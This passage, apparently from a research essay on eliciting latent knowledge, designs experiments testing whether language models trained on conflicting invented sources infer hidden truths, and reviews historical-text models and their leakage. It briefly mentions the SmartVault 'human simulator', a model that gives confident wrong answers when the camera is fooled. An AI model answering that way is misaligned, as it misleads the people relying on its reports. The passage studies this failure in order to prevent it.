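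Bengio also argued that even an incomplete solution could be useful. At worst, he said, the system would report only what humans would say could be deduced, and answer "unknown" to the rest. It would withhold some knowledge, but users could trust its confident answers, at least as data and computing power increased. The human simulator in the SmartVault has a more serious fault, because it gives confident, wrong answers when the camera shows a false picture. Contextualization guards against this by keeping doubtful human judgements out of the factual observations. According to the later paper, however, contextualization may introduce rare errors, and its target, the Bayesian posterior, can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

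The paper also describes its solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as partial. A network might contain information that it cannot express in statements. Whether probes could find that information is a separate question.

### Tests of the proposal

Bengio and colleagues say researchers should test two premises in any working system: factual latent dominance, and the assumption that the Predictor will interpret factual statements as intended. They suggest inspecting the latent variables that the Explainer proposes and comparing the Predictor's answers to closely matched questions. The table lists the comparisons, with an assessment of whether a variable that meant "careful authors would say X" could pass them.

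| Test | What researchers would compare | Could the wrong variable pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched queries | "X is true" and "this source said X" | Yes, unless the source is itself one of the careful authors |
| Paraphrase and translation | The same claim in different words or languages | Yes |
| Contradiction | A claim and its denial, whose probabilities should add up to 1 | Yes, if it represents what the authors would say and not only what they have said |
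| Entailment | A claim and its consequences, which cannot be less probable than the claim | Yes, for consequences that the authors would recognise |
| New subjects | Factual queries on subjects that the training data covered mostly through communication acts | Yes, if it represents expert opinion on those subjects |

These tests could still reveal important failures. A Predictor that gave the same probability to "the Earth is flat" and "the Flat Earth Society said that the Earth is flat" would not have learned to distinguish a claim from a report of it. A subtler failure would be to treat "X is true" as if it meant "careful authors say X". To detect this, researchers could compare the model's probabilities for those two statements when careful authors agree on X but are wrong, and the training data also contain measurements that contradict X. A model that represented truth should give a low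 probability to "X is true" and a high one to "careful authors say X". A model that gave both a high probability might have learned the wrong meaning of "true" or given the measurements too little weight, so researchers would also need to vary how strong the measurements were.

Bengio and colleagues leave experimental validation to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that small demonstrations were needed to show that the method improves honesty without reducing capability. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

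## What would cross-checking unreliable sources reveal?

A laboratory could test the compression argument on a small scale with invented facts and sources. If a model has inferred the facts behind its sources' reports, it should be able to predict what a source would say about a fact that source has never discussed, even when the other sources are unreliable. No published study appears to have run this experiment in full, although several have run parts of it.

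### The design

The researchers invent several thousand yes-or-no facts, such as whether a mineral called tavrite dissolves in water, and decide each answer with a virtual coin toss. They also invent some newspapers and give each a reliability. A program then writes the newspapers' reports. A newspaper with a reliability of 0.7 gives the correct answer about 70 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the other newspapers' errors. The researchers know all the answers and reliabilities, but the training documents contain only the reports.

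Each document contains a single report, so the model can combine reports from different newspapers only by connecting separate documents. Each newspaper covers only some of the facts, and the researchers test the model on some of the missing combinations of newspaper and fact. For example, the *Courier* and the *Lantern* might report on tavrite while the *Register* does not. After training, the researchers give the model the opening of a *Register* article about tavrite and record the probability it assigns to "yes".

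Earlier experiments suggest how to write the documents. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, with an invented newspaper named at the beginning or end of each. The model's internal representations separated the newspapers that usually agreed with other texts from those that did not, but only when the name came first. The study also found that models favour details written in the style of a newspaper over conflicting details in the style of a novel, so all the sources in the proposed experiment should write alike. Each report should also appear in several wordings. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 could not act on descriptions of chatbots that it had seen in only one wording, so they paraphrased each description in 300 ways.

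### When two sources say "no" and the answer is probably "yes"

Suppose that the *Courier* has a reliability of 0.7, the *Lantern* 0.2 and the *Register* 0.9. The *Courier* and the *Lantern* both say that tavrite does not dissolve. The *Lantern* is wrong four times out of five, so its "no" is evidence for "yes", and stronger evidence than the *Courier*'s "no" is against it. Starting from even odds, the odds of "yes" become

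(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 12/7

which is a probability of 0.63. The *Register* will say "yes" if the answer is "yes" and it is right, or if the answer is "no" and it is wrong:

0.632 × 0.9 + 0.368 × 0.1 = 0.605

A testimony model should therefore give a probability of about 0.61 to the *Register* reporting "yes", although every report it has seen on tavrite says "no". Counting votes or copying the better source would give "no". The *Register* agrees with the *Courier* on 66 percent of facts, so a model that predicted the *Register*'s report from the *Courier*'s alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.34.

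In the opposite case, the *Courier* says "no" and the *Lantern* says "yes", and both reports are evidence for "no". The probability that tavrite dissolves falls to 0.10, and the *Register* should say "yes" with a probability of only 0.18. A testimony model should therefore be more confident when these two newspapers disagree than when they agree, whereas a vote counter would treat the disagreement as a tie.

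Researchers could also use a factual query, asking the model whether tavrite dissolves. But the reports fit just as well if every source's reliability and every answer is reversed. A model with this reversed solution would put the probability of "yes" at 0.37 instead of 0.63, yet it would still predict a "yes" from the *Register* with a probability of 0.61. Predictions of held-out reports can therefore test whether the model has the right structure, but they can't detect the reversal. The factual query can, and the model could learn which version is correct only from an anchor or an assumption about the sources.

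### Predicting reports from patterns of agreement

A model could pass this test without inferring anything about tavrite. If you know that two friends nearly always disagree about films, you can predict one friend's opinion from the other's without knowing anything about the film. In the same way, a model might learn from other facts that the *Register* agrees with the *Courier* 66 percent of the time and with the *Lantern* only 26 percent of the time. Treating these as separate clues, it would calculate odds of

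(0.34 / 0.66) × (0.74 / 0.26) = 1.47

for a "yes" from the *Register*, which is a probability of 0.59. To tell this apart from 0.61, researchers would have to average over many facts. Even that would not help if all three newspapers had covered thousands of other facts together, because the model could then learn directly that the *Register* says "yes" 61 percent of the time when the other two say "no". The contrarian case rules out vote counting and copying, but not a table of which sources agree.

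### Sources that never discuss the same fact

The laboratory can prevent this by testing sources that have no entry in the table. It could use four new sources, A, B, C and D, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Some facts have reports from A and B, others from B and D, and others from C and D. A and C never report on the same fact.

| Pair | Facts in common during training | Agreement rate | 2 × rate − 1 |
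|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Many | 74% | 0.48 |
| B and D | Many | 56% | 0.12 |
| C and D | Many | 54% | 0.08 |
| A and C | None | 66% (predicted) | 0.32 (predicted) |

If one hidden fact lies behind each set of reports, each number in the last column is the product of two quantities, one for each source, as in the earlier calculation of reliability from agreement. We can therefore predict the missing number from the other three:

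AC = AB × CD / BD = 0.48 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.32

B and D cancel, and rescaling 0.32 gives an agreement rate of 66 percent. To test this, the researchers add facts that only A has reported on and ask the model what C would say. The model should predict that C agrees with A about two-thirds of the time.

A model that had learned only which pairs of sources agree would have no basis for this prediction. It could guess B's report from A's, D's from B's and C's from D's, but the errors would accumulate. The three rescaled rates would multiply to 0.48 × 0.12 × 0.08, or about 0.005, so its predicted agreement rate for A and C would be 50.2 percent, barely above chance. The formula divides by BD because A and C both respond to the fact itself, not to each other through a chain of other sources.

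Statisticians use the same relationship to fill gaps in data from online workers. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give a version for questions with any number of answers. It uses two connecting workers to estimate how the labels of two others, who never labelled the same item, would match. A company can assign the connecting pair, and a laboratory that writes its own training documents can do the same. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, proved that such comparisons between pairs can be enough to estimate every worker's error rates, even if each worker labels only part of the data. Their proof assumes that workers err independently, which they admit is debatable, and that for each possible answer, at least one worker rarely gives it by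 mistake.

The three pairs in the table are enough to predict how often A and C agree, but not to determine how reliable each source is. Reliabilities of 1.0, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.625 for A, B, C and D would produce the same three agreement rates and the same 66 percent for A and C, but a different rate for A and D. Researchers should therefore not test the model on A and D unless other facts connect the two sources.

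A cruder model might also come close to 66 percent by accident, by predicting that any two sources agree at the average of the three observed rates, which is 61 percent. Lowering C's reliability to 0.3, so that it is usually wrong, would expose such a model. C would then agree with D on 46 percent of facts, and the formula predicts that it would agree with A on only 34 percent. The cruder model would still predict 59 percent, the new average of the observed rates.

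The next table gives the predictions of each kind of model, including simple and more capable versions of the imitator and the consensus tracker.

| Model | *Register* says "yes" after two reports of "no" | A and C agree, if C's reliability is 0.7 | A and C agree, if C's reliability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source imitator that knows only each source's own habits | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Source imitator that copies the most similar source | 0.34 | 50% | 50% |
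| Source imitator that knows which pairs agree | 0.59 | 50% | 50% |
| Consensus tracker that counts votes and treats all sources alike | Below 0.50 | 61% | 59% |
| Consensus tracker that learns how closely each source follows a hidden shared opinion | 0.61 | 66% | 34% |
| Testimony model | 0.61 | 66% | 34% |

### Choosing sources that a model can learn from

A source with a reliability of 0.6 makes the arithmetic easy to follow but would be a poor choice in practice. C and D agree on 54 percent of facts, so knowing D's report lowers the average loss on C's report by only 0.003, compared with 0.12 for A and B. Training would therefore do very little to teach the model how C and D are related.

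Weak sources also make the prediction uncertain. With 1,000 facts for each pair, chance variation in the three observed rates would typically move the predicted agreement of A and C by about 8 percentage points in either direction. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), a paper on combining noisy labels, proves an upper limit on the error of a closely related method that estimates accuracy from three sources at a time. That limit is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the weakest source's distance from chance accuracy, so halving the distance makes the limit 32 times as large.

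If the laboratory set D's reliability to 0.9 instead, the typical error with 1,000 facts per pair would fall to about 2 points, and D's reports would lower the loss on C's reports by 0.05. The formula would still predict 66 percent for A and C, while going through B and D in steps would give 54 percent.

### Controls

Copying is the most important thing to control for, because it makes sources agree whether or not their reports are true. If D copied every report from B, the formula would predict 56 percent agreement between A and C instead of the correct 66. The laboratory could also test whether a model can detect copying. It would train one model on data in which a newspaper called the *Echo* makes its own judgements, and a second model on data in which the *Echo* repeats the *Courier*'s reports. The *Echo* would be right 70 percent of the time in both datasets.

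Suppose the *Courier* and the *Echo* both say "yes" and an independent source with a reliability of 0.8 says "no". If the *Echo* judges for itself, the probability of "yes" is 0.58. If it copies the *Courier*, the probability is 0.37. A testimony model that detects the copying should therefore change its answer from "yes" to "no".

Studies with prompts suggest that language models may have trouble cross-checking sources. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources and swapped the sources' track records. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source that now had the better record, but it hardly reacted to whether several reports came from independent evidence. GPT-5.4 reacted strongly to independence but only slightly to track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5 percent of the time, yet swapping the records did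 not change how often it chose each answer.

The laboratory should also vary the number of paraphrases of each report independently of the newspaper's reliability. If reliable newspapers had more paraphrases per report than unreliable ones, a model could do well by following whichever claim it had seen most often. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources in a prompt.

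Reliability may also depend on the subject. Imagine two newspapers that are each right 90 percent of the time on chemistry and 50 percent on history, or 70 percent overall. If each were right 70 percent of the time on both subjects, they would agree on 58 percent of facts. They would instead agree on 66 percent, because they are both good at the same subject. If one specialised in chemistry and the other in history, they would agree on only 50 percent. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement rates separately for each subject, and test whether the language model weighs a newspaper's reports differently on different subjects. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) goes further and estimates how likely each annotator is to be right about each item.

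Finally, the laboratory could introduce a newspaper that the model has hardly seen. Suppose half of the established newspapers have a reliability of 0.9 and half 0.3. A new one, the *Beacon*, publishes five reports on facts about which the other newspapers leave little doubt, and four of the five are right. The odds that it belongs to the better group are

(0.9 / 0.3)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.7) = 11.6

so its expected reliability is 0.85. If the only other report on some new fact is a "no" from one of the worse newspapers, the *Beacon* should say "yes" with a probability of 0.64. The researchers could put the five reports in the prompt without saying which are right, so that the model would have to judge them by what it had learned in training.

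An imitator that groups authors into personas could also place the *Beacon* in the better group. It would then have no article to reproduce, because nobody in that group had covered the new fact. It might still succeed if it had learned that good newspapers tend to contradict bad ones, so for this test, too, the two groups should never have discussed the same facts.

### The closest experiments so far

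In language-model training, the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues comes closest to a test of cross-checking. It held out combinations of author and operator and tested the model's predictions for them. But a model could make those predictions by finding the most similar author, and the experiment did not test sources that never overlapped.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested how a model learns which source to follow. Two groups of invented newspapers gave conflicting details about each person. For some people, the training data also included unattributed biographies, up to nine in ten of which agreed with the first group. For the others, it contained only the two conflicting versions, and the model came to favour the first group's version. It did so even when the groups differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. However, both groups had reported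 on every person in the test, so the model never had to predict a missing report. A model that only tracked consensus would also favour the group that usually agreed with the majority.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the earlier source-trust experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as models inferring how reliable a source is. The proposed experiment would test that interpretation with held-out reports from sources that had never covered the same facts, which the earlier experiments did not include. Abreu and colleagues trained models on documents from many unreliable experts, but the documents did not name the experts, so the models could not learn which ones to trust.

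Research on learning from several annotators has the opposite limitation. Its methods often recover a hidden answer because their designers built a hidden answer into the model. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012), like Dawid and Skene's method, estimates the answers and the quality of the sources together. In its example, the method should conclude from conflicting film databases that Johnny Depp appeared in the fourth *Pirates* film but not in *Harry Potter*. *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) trains a neural network directly on the labels of several unreliable annotators by adding a layer that accounts for their biases. These methods show that conflicting sources can contain enough information to recover the answer, but not that a language model without such a layer would recover it.

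The closest test of contrarian sources is *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. Raising a source's stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have multiplied its effect on the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but multiplied it by only about 4.3 in one model and 1.5 in the other. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave fictional informants track records and tested whether these affected trust in natural and spiritual explanations equally. Both studies described the source in the prompt, so the models did not have to work out its reliability from conflicting training documents.

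### What success would mean

If a model predicted that A and C would agree 66 percent of the time, and 34 percent when C was a contrarian, we could conclude that it combined the reports on each fact as if they had a common cause. That would be strong evidence of a shared hidden variable and would count against every model in the table that lacks one, including the imitator with information about which pairs agree.

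Cross-checking unreliable sources would not show that the variable represented truth. The "fact" about tavrite is a coin toss inside a computer program, and the laboratory could equally call it "the rumour in town". A model that tracks a hidden shared opinion therefore passes every test passed by one that reasons about testimony, and only evidence from outside the reports could distinguish the two.

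Success would also be evidence of what a model can learn from documents designed for the purpose. Ordinary text rarely contains so many independent, clearly labeled reports on the same question, so a model trained on it might never have learned to combine them this way.

### What failure could mean

A model might fail simply because it had not trained for long enough. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, the preference for the better group of newspapers kept growing until the tenth pass through the data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models can infer hidden values from separate training documents, but often need a lot of evidence. GPT-3.5 could identify an unnamed city as Paris after training on about 5,000 statements of its distance or direction from other places, and one logic task used up to 32,000 examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so larger models may succeed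 where a small one fails.

Training for too long could cause a different problem, because once the language model has memorised every report, a hidden variable can no longer reduce its loss on the training documents. The researchers should therefore test the model repeatedly during training. They should also fit a standard statistical model, such as Dawid and Skene's, to the same reports. If that method also failed to predict the held-out reports, the problem would be in the data.

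Where a model fails would help to identify the reason.

| First test that the model fails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recalling reports that were in its training data | Too little training |
| Predicting held-out reports by sources that have covered other facts together | It stored the reports but did not learn how the sources are related |
| Predicting agreement between sources that never overlap | It learned which pairs agree, without a shared hidden variable |
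| Discounting copied reports | It combines reports but treats them all as independent |

Only the third of these failures would be direct evidence against a testimony model, and only if the statistical method had succeeded on the same data. The second could also occur because the sources' names had little effect on the model's answers, as was apparently the case in *Believe It or Not*.

A model may also have learned each report but be unable to combine them in a single step. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on experts who each knew about one area, then asked it questions that required facts from two areas. It had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60 percent of them correctly. Researchers should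 therefore run the cross-checking test both with and without written reasoning, because a model that succeeded only with written reasoning might have combined the reports while answering rather than during training.

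## Can a model recover a truth that no author states?

The newspapers in the cross-checking experiment answered only "yes" or "no", so even a careless one was sometimes right. A question about a quantity allows a harder test, because every author can give a wrong figure. If a model still gives the right figure, it cannot have copied it from an author or picked the most common answer. The true figure also differs from the middle of the authors' answers here, so the model's answer can show which of the two its hidden variable represents.

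### Three inspectors and a water tank

Suppose three inspectors publish the capacities of water tanks. Inspector A always overstates the capacity by 2 litres, B understates it by 1 and C overstates it by 4. For a new tank they report 14, 11 and 16 litres. The true capacity is 12 litres, which none of them reports.

Each report is the sum of two unknowns:

report = true capacity + inspector's offset

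A model that has read reports on many tanks can learn how the inspectors differ. A always reports 3 litres more than B, and C always reports 2 litres more than A. But if we add the same number to every true capacity and subtract it from every offset, the reports stay the same. The table shows four sets of offsets that fit every report.

| Offsets of A, B and C | True capacity of the new tank | Reports |
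|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, +4 | 12 | 14, 11, 16 |
| 0, −3, +2 | 14 | 14, 11, 16 |
| −1, −4, +1 | 15 | 14, 11, 16 |
| +7, +4, +9 | 7 | 14, 11, 16 |

The reports determine the offsets only up to a common shift, so infinitely many solutions fit them, compared with the two mirror-image solutions for yes-or-no questions. Ten thousand more reports from the same inspectors would not narrow them down. Assuming that the offsets average zero would give 13.7 litres, which is too high by the average of the real offsets.

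Measuring one other tank independently is enough to find the inspectors' offsets. If someone fills that tank from a calibrated jug and finds that it holds 20 litres, while the inspectors report 22, 19 and 24, their offsets are +2, −1 and +4 litres. Subtracting these from their reports on the new tank gives 12 litres each time. If each report also contained a random error of about 1 litre, one measured tank would fix the common shift to within about 0.6 litres, and nine would fix it to within about 0.2.

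Physicists once had this problem with the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan calculated it from the motion of charged oil drops, and in 1917 he gave a value of 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The modern value is 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰. His was lower because he had used too low a figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same figure would have made the same error, so agreement between laboratories could not reveal it. Physicists traced the error in the 1930s, after a different method based on X-rays gave a higher result.

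Knowledge of how facts fit together can sometimes replace a measurement. Suppose a builder joins a 12-litre tank to a 20-litre tank, and A reports 14 litres for the first, 22 for the second and 34 for the joined tank. Capacities add, but 14 and 22 make 36, so A's figures cannot all be right. If A adds the same amount to every figure, that amount is the 2-litre excess. The check would miss a proportional error. If A overstated everything by 10 percent, the reports would be 13.2, 22 and 35.2 litres, which add up.

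### Ruling out smoothing

An answer of 12 litres would not by itself show that a model had worked out the offsets, because 12 lies between 11 and 14, and a model that is unsure may give a figure within the range of those it has read.

Researchers can control for this by leaving out B's report. A says 14 and C says 16, so any average of the two is between 14 and 16, but the truth is below 14. Researchers can also train a second copy of the model on the same reports but with anchors 3 litres higher, which raises the right answer to 15.

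| How the model combines the reports | A, B and C report | Only A and C report | All three report, anchors 3 litres higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle report | 14 | 14 or 16 | 14 |
| Averages the reports | 13.7 | 15 | 13.7 |
| Corrects for differences between inspectors, assuming that their offsets average zero | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Corrects for offsets learned from anchors | 12 | 12 | 15 |

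The third row describes a capable consensus tracker. When only A and C report, it gives a figure below both reports. An answer outside the reported range therefore rules out smoothing, but it does not show that the model tracks the truth. The last column distinguishes a consensus tracker from a model that tracks the truth, because only a model that uses the anchors changes its answer.

Researchers should also look at how the model spreads its probability across answers. A model that gave 14, 11 and 16 a third each would have an average of 13.7 while giving 13.7 itself no probability. A model that had inferred the capacity should put most of its probability on 12.

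A source imitator could still pass by treating the jug readings as coming from a fourth author who always writes a figure 2 litres below A's. To make this harder, the training documents could contain several kinds of anchor, such as the weight of the water in a full tank or the time the tank takes to fill at a known rate. The researchers could then ask the model a question that none of the documents discuss, such as whether 13 litres of water would overflow the new tank. The water would overflow if the tank holds 12 litres, but not if it holds 13.7. The more such questions the model answers correctly, the less its hidden variable looks like a prediction of what one author would write.

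### Inferring a fact from scattered documents

Language models can infer some facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 models read only the distances and directions of five unnamed cities from other places, yet they named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. To prevent the models from finding the answer from a close neighbour, an easy solution of the kind that smoothing provides, the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, apart from the other unnamed places.

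The researchers altered each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so most of the distances were slightly wrong. They were as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors did not depend on who was reporting, because the documents named no sources. A model could recover the truth by letting the errors cancel, as they do in a majority vote among independent authors, without having to discover that a source was biased.

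Two other results matter for designing a test with biased sources. When the unnamed city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers provided distances to nearby Turkish cities. Associations from earlier training can evidently outweigh the evidence about a particular case, so invented tanks are safer test subjects than real cities. In another task, each document recorded one toss of a coin, and the models had to tell whether the coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. All of them favoured 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin favoured it more strongly. The difference let the researchers classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. A model can therefore contain information about a hidden quantity that its preferred answer does not reveal.

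The model apparently made the inference about cities during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it did no better than its baseline.

Adding unreliable sources to this experiment would be simple. Each distance could come from a named surveyor with a constant error, which would be detectable because the true distances must fit together on a map. Suppose a town lies on a straight road between two cities 1,000 kilometres apart, and a surveyor puts it 450 kilometres from one and 650 from the other. These distances add up to 1,100 kilometres, which is 100 too many. If the surveyor always errs by the same amount, each distance is 50 kilometres too long, and the true distances are 400 and 600. A satellite navigation receiver corrects the error of its own clock in much the same way.

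The source-trust experiments that *Out-of-Context Abduction* reinterprets included unreliable sources, but the more reliable source stated the answer. Studies of hidden quantities have not included unreliable sources. No published experiment seems to combine unreliable sources with an answer that no source states.

### Random errors and coherent errors

One version of the compression argument holds that false beliefs are harder to compress than true ones. If so, a model might come to favour the truth without an anchor. Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one version of the data and coherent in another, meaning that one false rule produced the error in every problem of the same type.

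The measurement needs some care. Suppose an error can take ten forms. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The correct solution then wins every one-to-one comparison, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

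share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

If each problem has one correct and one wrong solution, a model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50 percent. The table gives the main results. Its last row comes from larger models, tested on problems that were not in their training data.

| Errors in the training data | Parameters | Share of the correct solution | Share expected from frequencies alone |
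|---|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 86 million | 59.0% | 50% |
| Four random errors per problem | 86 million | 36.1% | 20% |
| One coherent false rule per type of problem | 86 million | 48.8% | 50% |
| Errors that follow a pattern the model can learn | 474 million | 43.4% | About 50% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share 9 points above its frequency. Smaller models showed no such preference on these data, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions they had never seen. When the wrong solutions followed one of the main coherent rules, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million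 parameters was 49.3 percent.

In the last row, the final digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The model could learn this pattern, and the correct solution lost its advantage. The correct solution still had about twice the probability of the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so the model had not simply switched to the false system. Krestnikov notes that the low share might mean only that the model had become less confident about the correct solution.

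These experiments offer limited support for the compression argument. Krestnikov has withdrawn a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that models disfavour a false system more strongly the longer its description. The claim was based on one-to-one comparisons, of which the correct solution won 47 percent when there was one false rule and 79 percent when there were two. But its share of the total probability was 47.9 percent with one false rule and 47.8 percent with two. It won more comparisons because the second false rule divided the probability of a wrong answer between two strings. A further test varied the number of constants a false rule had to store from 1 to 64, and the correct solution's share did not rise with that number.

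One coherent rule did lose to the correct solution, which had a share of 55.6 percent against it. The rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. Because the error is a constant offset, like inspector A's, it would be worth testing whether the correct steps that followed made it detectable.

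Frequency mattered a great deal for coherent errors. The model favoured the false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed it, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

The documents in these experiments named no authors, so the models could not weigh one source against another. Usually, half of the documents stated the right answer, so the experiments did not test whether a model can find a truth that no document states. But the results suggest that when all of a model's sources share an error, the model is unlikely to disfavour it unless other evidence in the training data conflicts with it, because shared errors are usually coherent. For example, textbooks that repeat a mistaken value all give the same one, and their authors adjust related figures to fit it.

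### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained language models only on historical text. This creates a natural experiment, because everyone who wrote the training documents may have believed something we now know to be false. The table describes three of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Latest intended text | Reported leakage of later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany |
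| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | Some text from after 1900 in the standard version |

Talkie's training data should contain Millikan's value for the electron's charge many times and the modern value never. It would be remarkable if Talkie gave the modern value, but we would learn little if it gave Millikan's. The evidence from X-rays had barely begun to appear by 1930, so even a model that reasoned perfectly about testimony might have given Millikan's value. A useful test needs an error that the whole era shared and evidence against it that was already in print.

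Mercury's orbit meets both conditions. By 1882, astronomers knew that the orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, but Einstein did not explain the difference until 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity. Success would be a striking example of a model recovering a truth that no author had stated. Failure would be weak evidence about testimony, because a model might recognise that the observations count against Newton's theory and still be unable to invent a better one. Disputed quantities would make better test cases, since correcting one may require only comparing two kinds of measurement.

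The published tests of these models mostly measure other things. Levine and colleagues measured the probability Talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probability to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also gave models trained on old text a few examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, Talkie decoded a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign. It had learned something from the prompt that no author in its training data could have told it, but it did not have to overcome any false testimony.

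Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Their 866 questions cover tasks such as supplying a missing sentence or answering as a particular kind of writer would, and nearly all the reference answers come from texts of the period. Among the models scored by the probability of the reference answers, Talkie did best, ahead of a model with the same design trained on modern web text. A model that reproduced its era's mistakes would do well on this benchmark. This is appropriate because historians want to know what people thought, but it means that the benchmark measures imitation. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, studied users instead. They had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a modern model, and those who used Talkie became less inclined to think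 that people in the past were more moral.

A version of GPT-1900 comes closer to what is needed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer's description of the model, reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. These observations serve as anchors because they conflict with what the authors in the model's training data believed. But the developer chose them because later physicists had found them important, and then gave them to the model. Finding such an observation among millions of pages and trusting it over the textbooks would be a separate achievement. Rewards can also carry modern knowledge into a model if the person setting them knows which explanations succeeded.

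### Leaks from the future

Leakage makes any success hard to interpret. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way libraries date journals and other series. A catalogue may record only the year in which a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913. Levine and colleagues mention that modern introductions and footnotes in old books can also cause leaks. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

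Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some other correct information. The version of TypewriterLM that did best on events before its cutoff answered correctly for 6.2 percent of them and for 0.1 percent of later events. The lower figure does not rule out that information about later events leaked into the training data, because a model that can recall only one in sixteen of the earlier events would probably also fail to recall most of the later ones that had leaked.

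Even rare leaks matter if inference is rarer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a given discovery leaked and the model can repeat it, and a 0.1 percent chance that the model would infer it from evidence from the period. A correct answer would then be about ten times as likely to come from a leak as from inference.

GPT-1900 may have been trained on some of the physics it is tested on. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes further training on physics texts from before 1905. These could include discussions of Max Planck's explanation of heat radiation, which he presented in 1900, so the model might simply remember the new physics. The developer also made a stricter version, which *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes as using only filtered texts from before 1900.

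A series of models with different training cutoffs could help. Luo and colleagues mention one called Ranke-4B, whose models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could ask each model for the charge of the electron. If the answer moved towards the modern value after the X-ray measurements were published but before most textbooks accepted them, the model would have given weight to the evidence and not just to the prevailing opinion. If it moved only when the textbooks did, the consensus tracker would explain it equally well. To check for leaks, they could remove the passages about X-ray measurements and train the model again. If the answer stayed close to the modern value, it would have come from something other than those passages.

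### Why new mathematical proofs do not settle the question

AI systems have now proved mathematical statements that nobody had been able to prove, so a model can do more than repeat what authors have written. This does not show that models weigh testimony, because a proof's validity does not depend on who believes the result.

Computers were finding unstated mathematical truths long before there were language models. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find that

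27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and 144⁵ both equal 61,917,364,224. No author had stated this equality, and it contradicted a conjecture by Euler. A computer found it by trying combinations of numbers and checking the sums, without any estimate of Euler's reliability.

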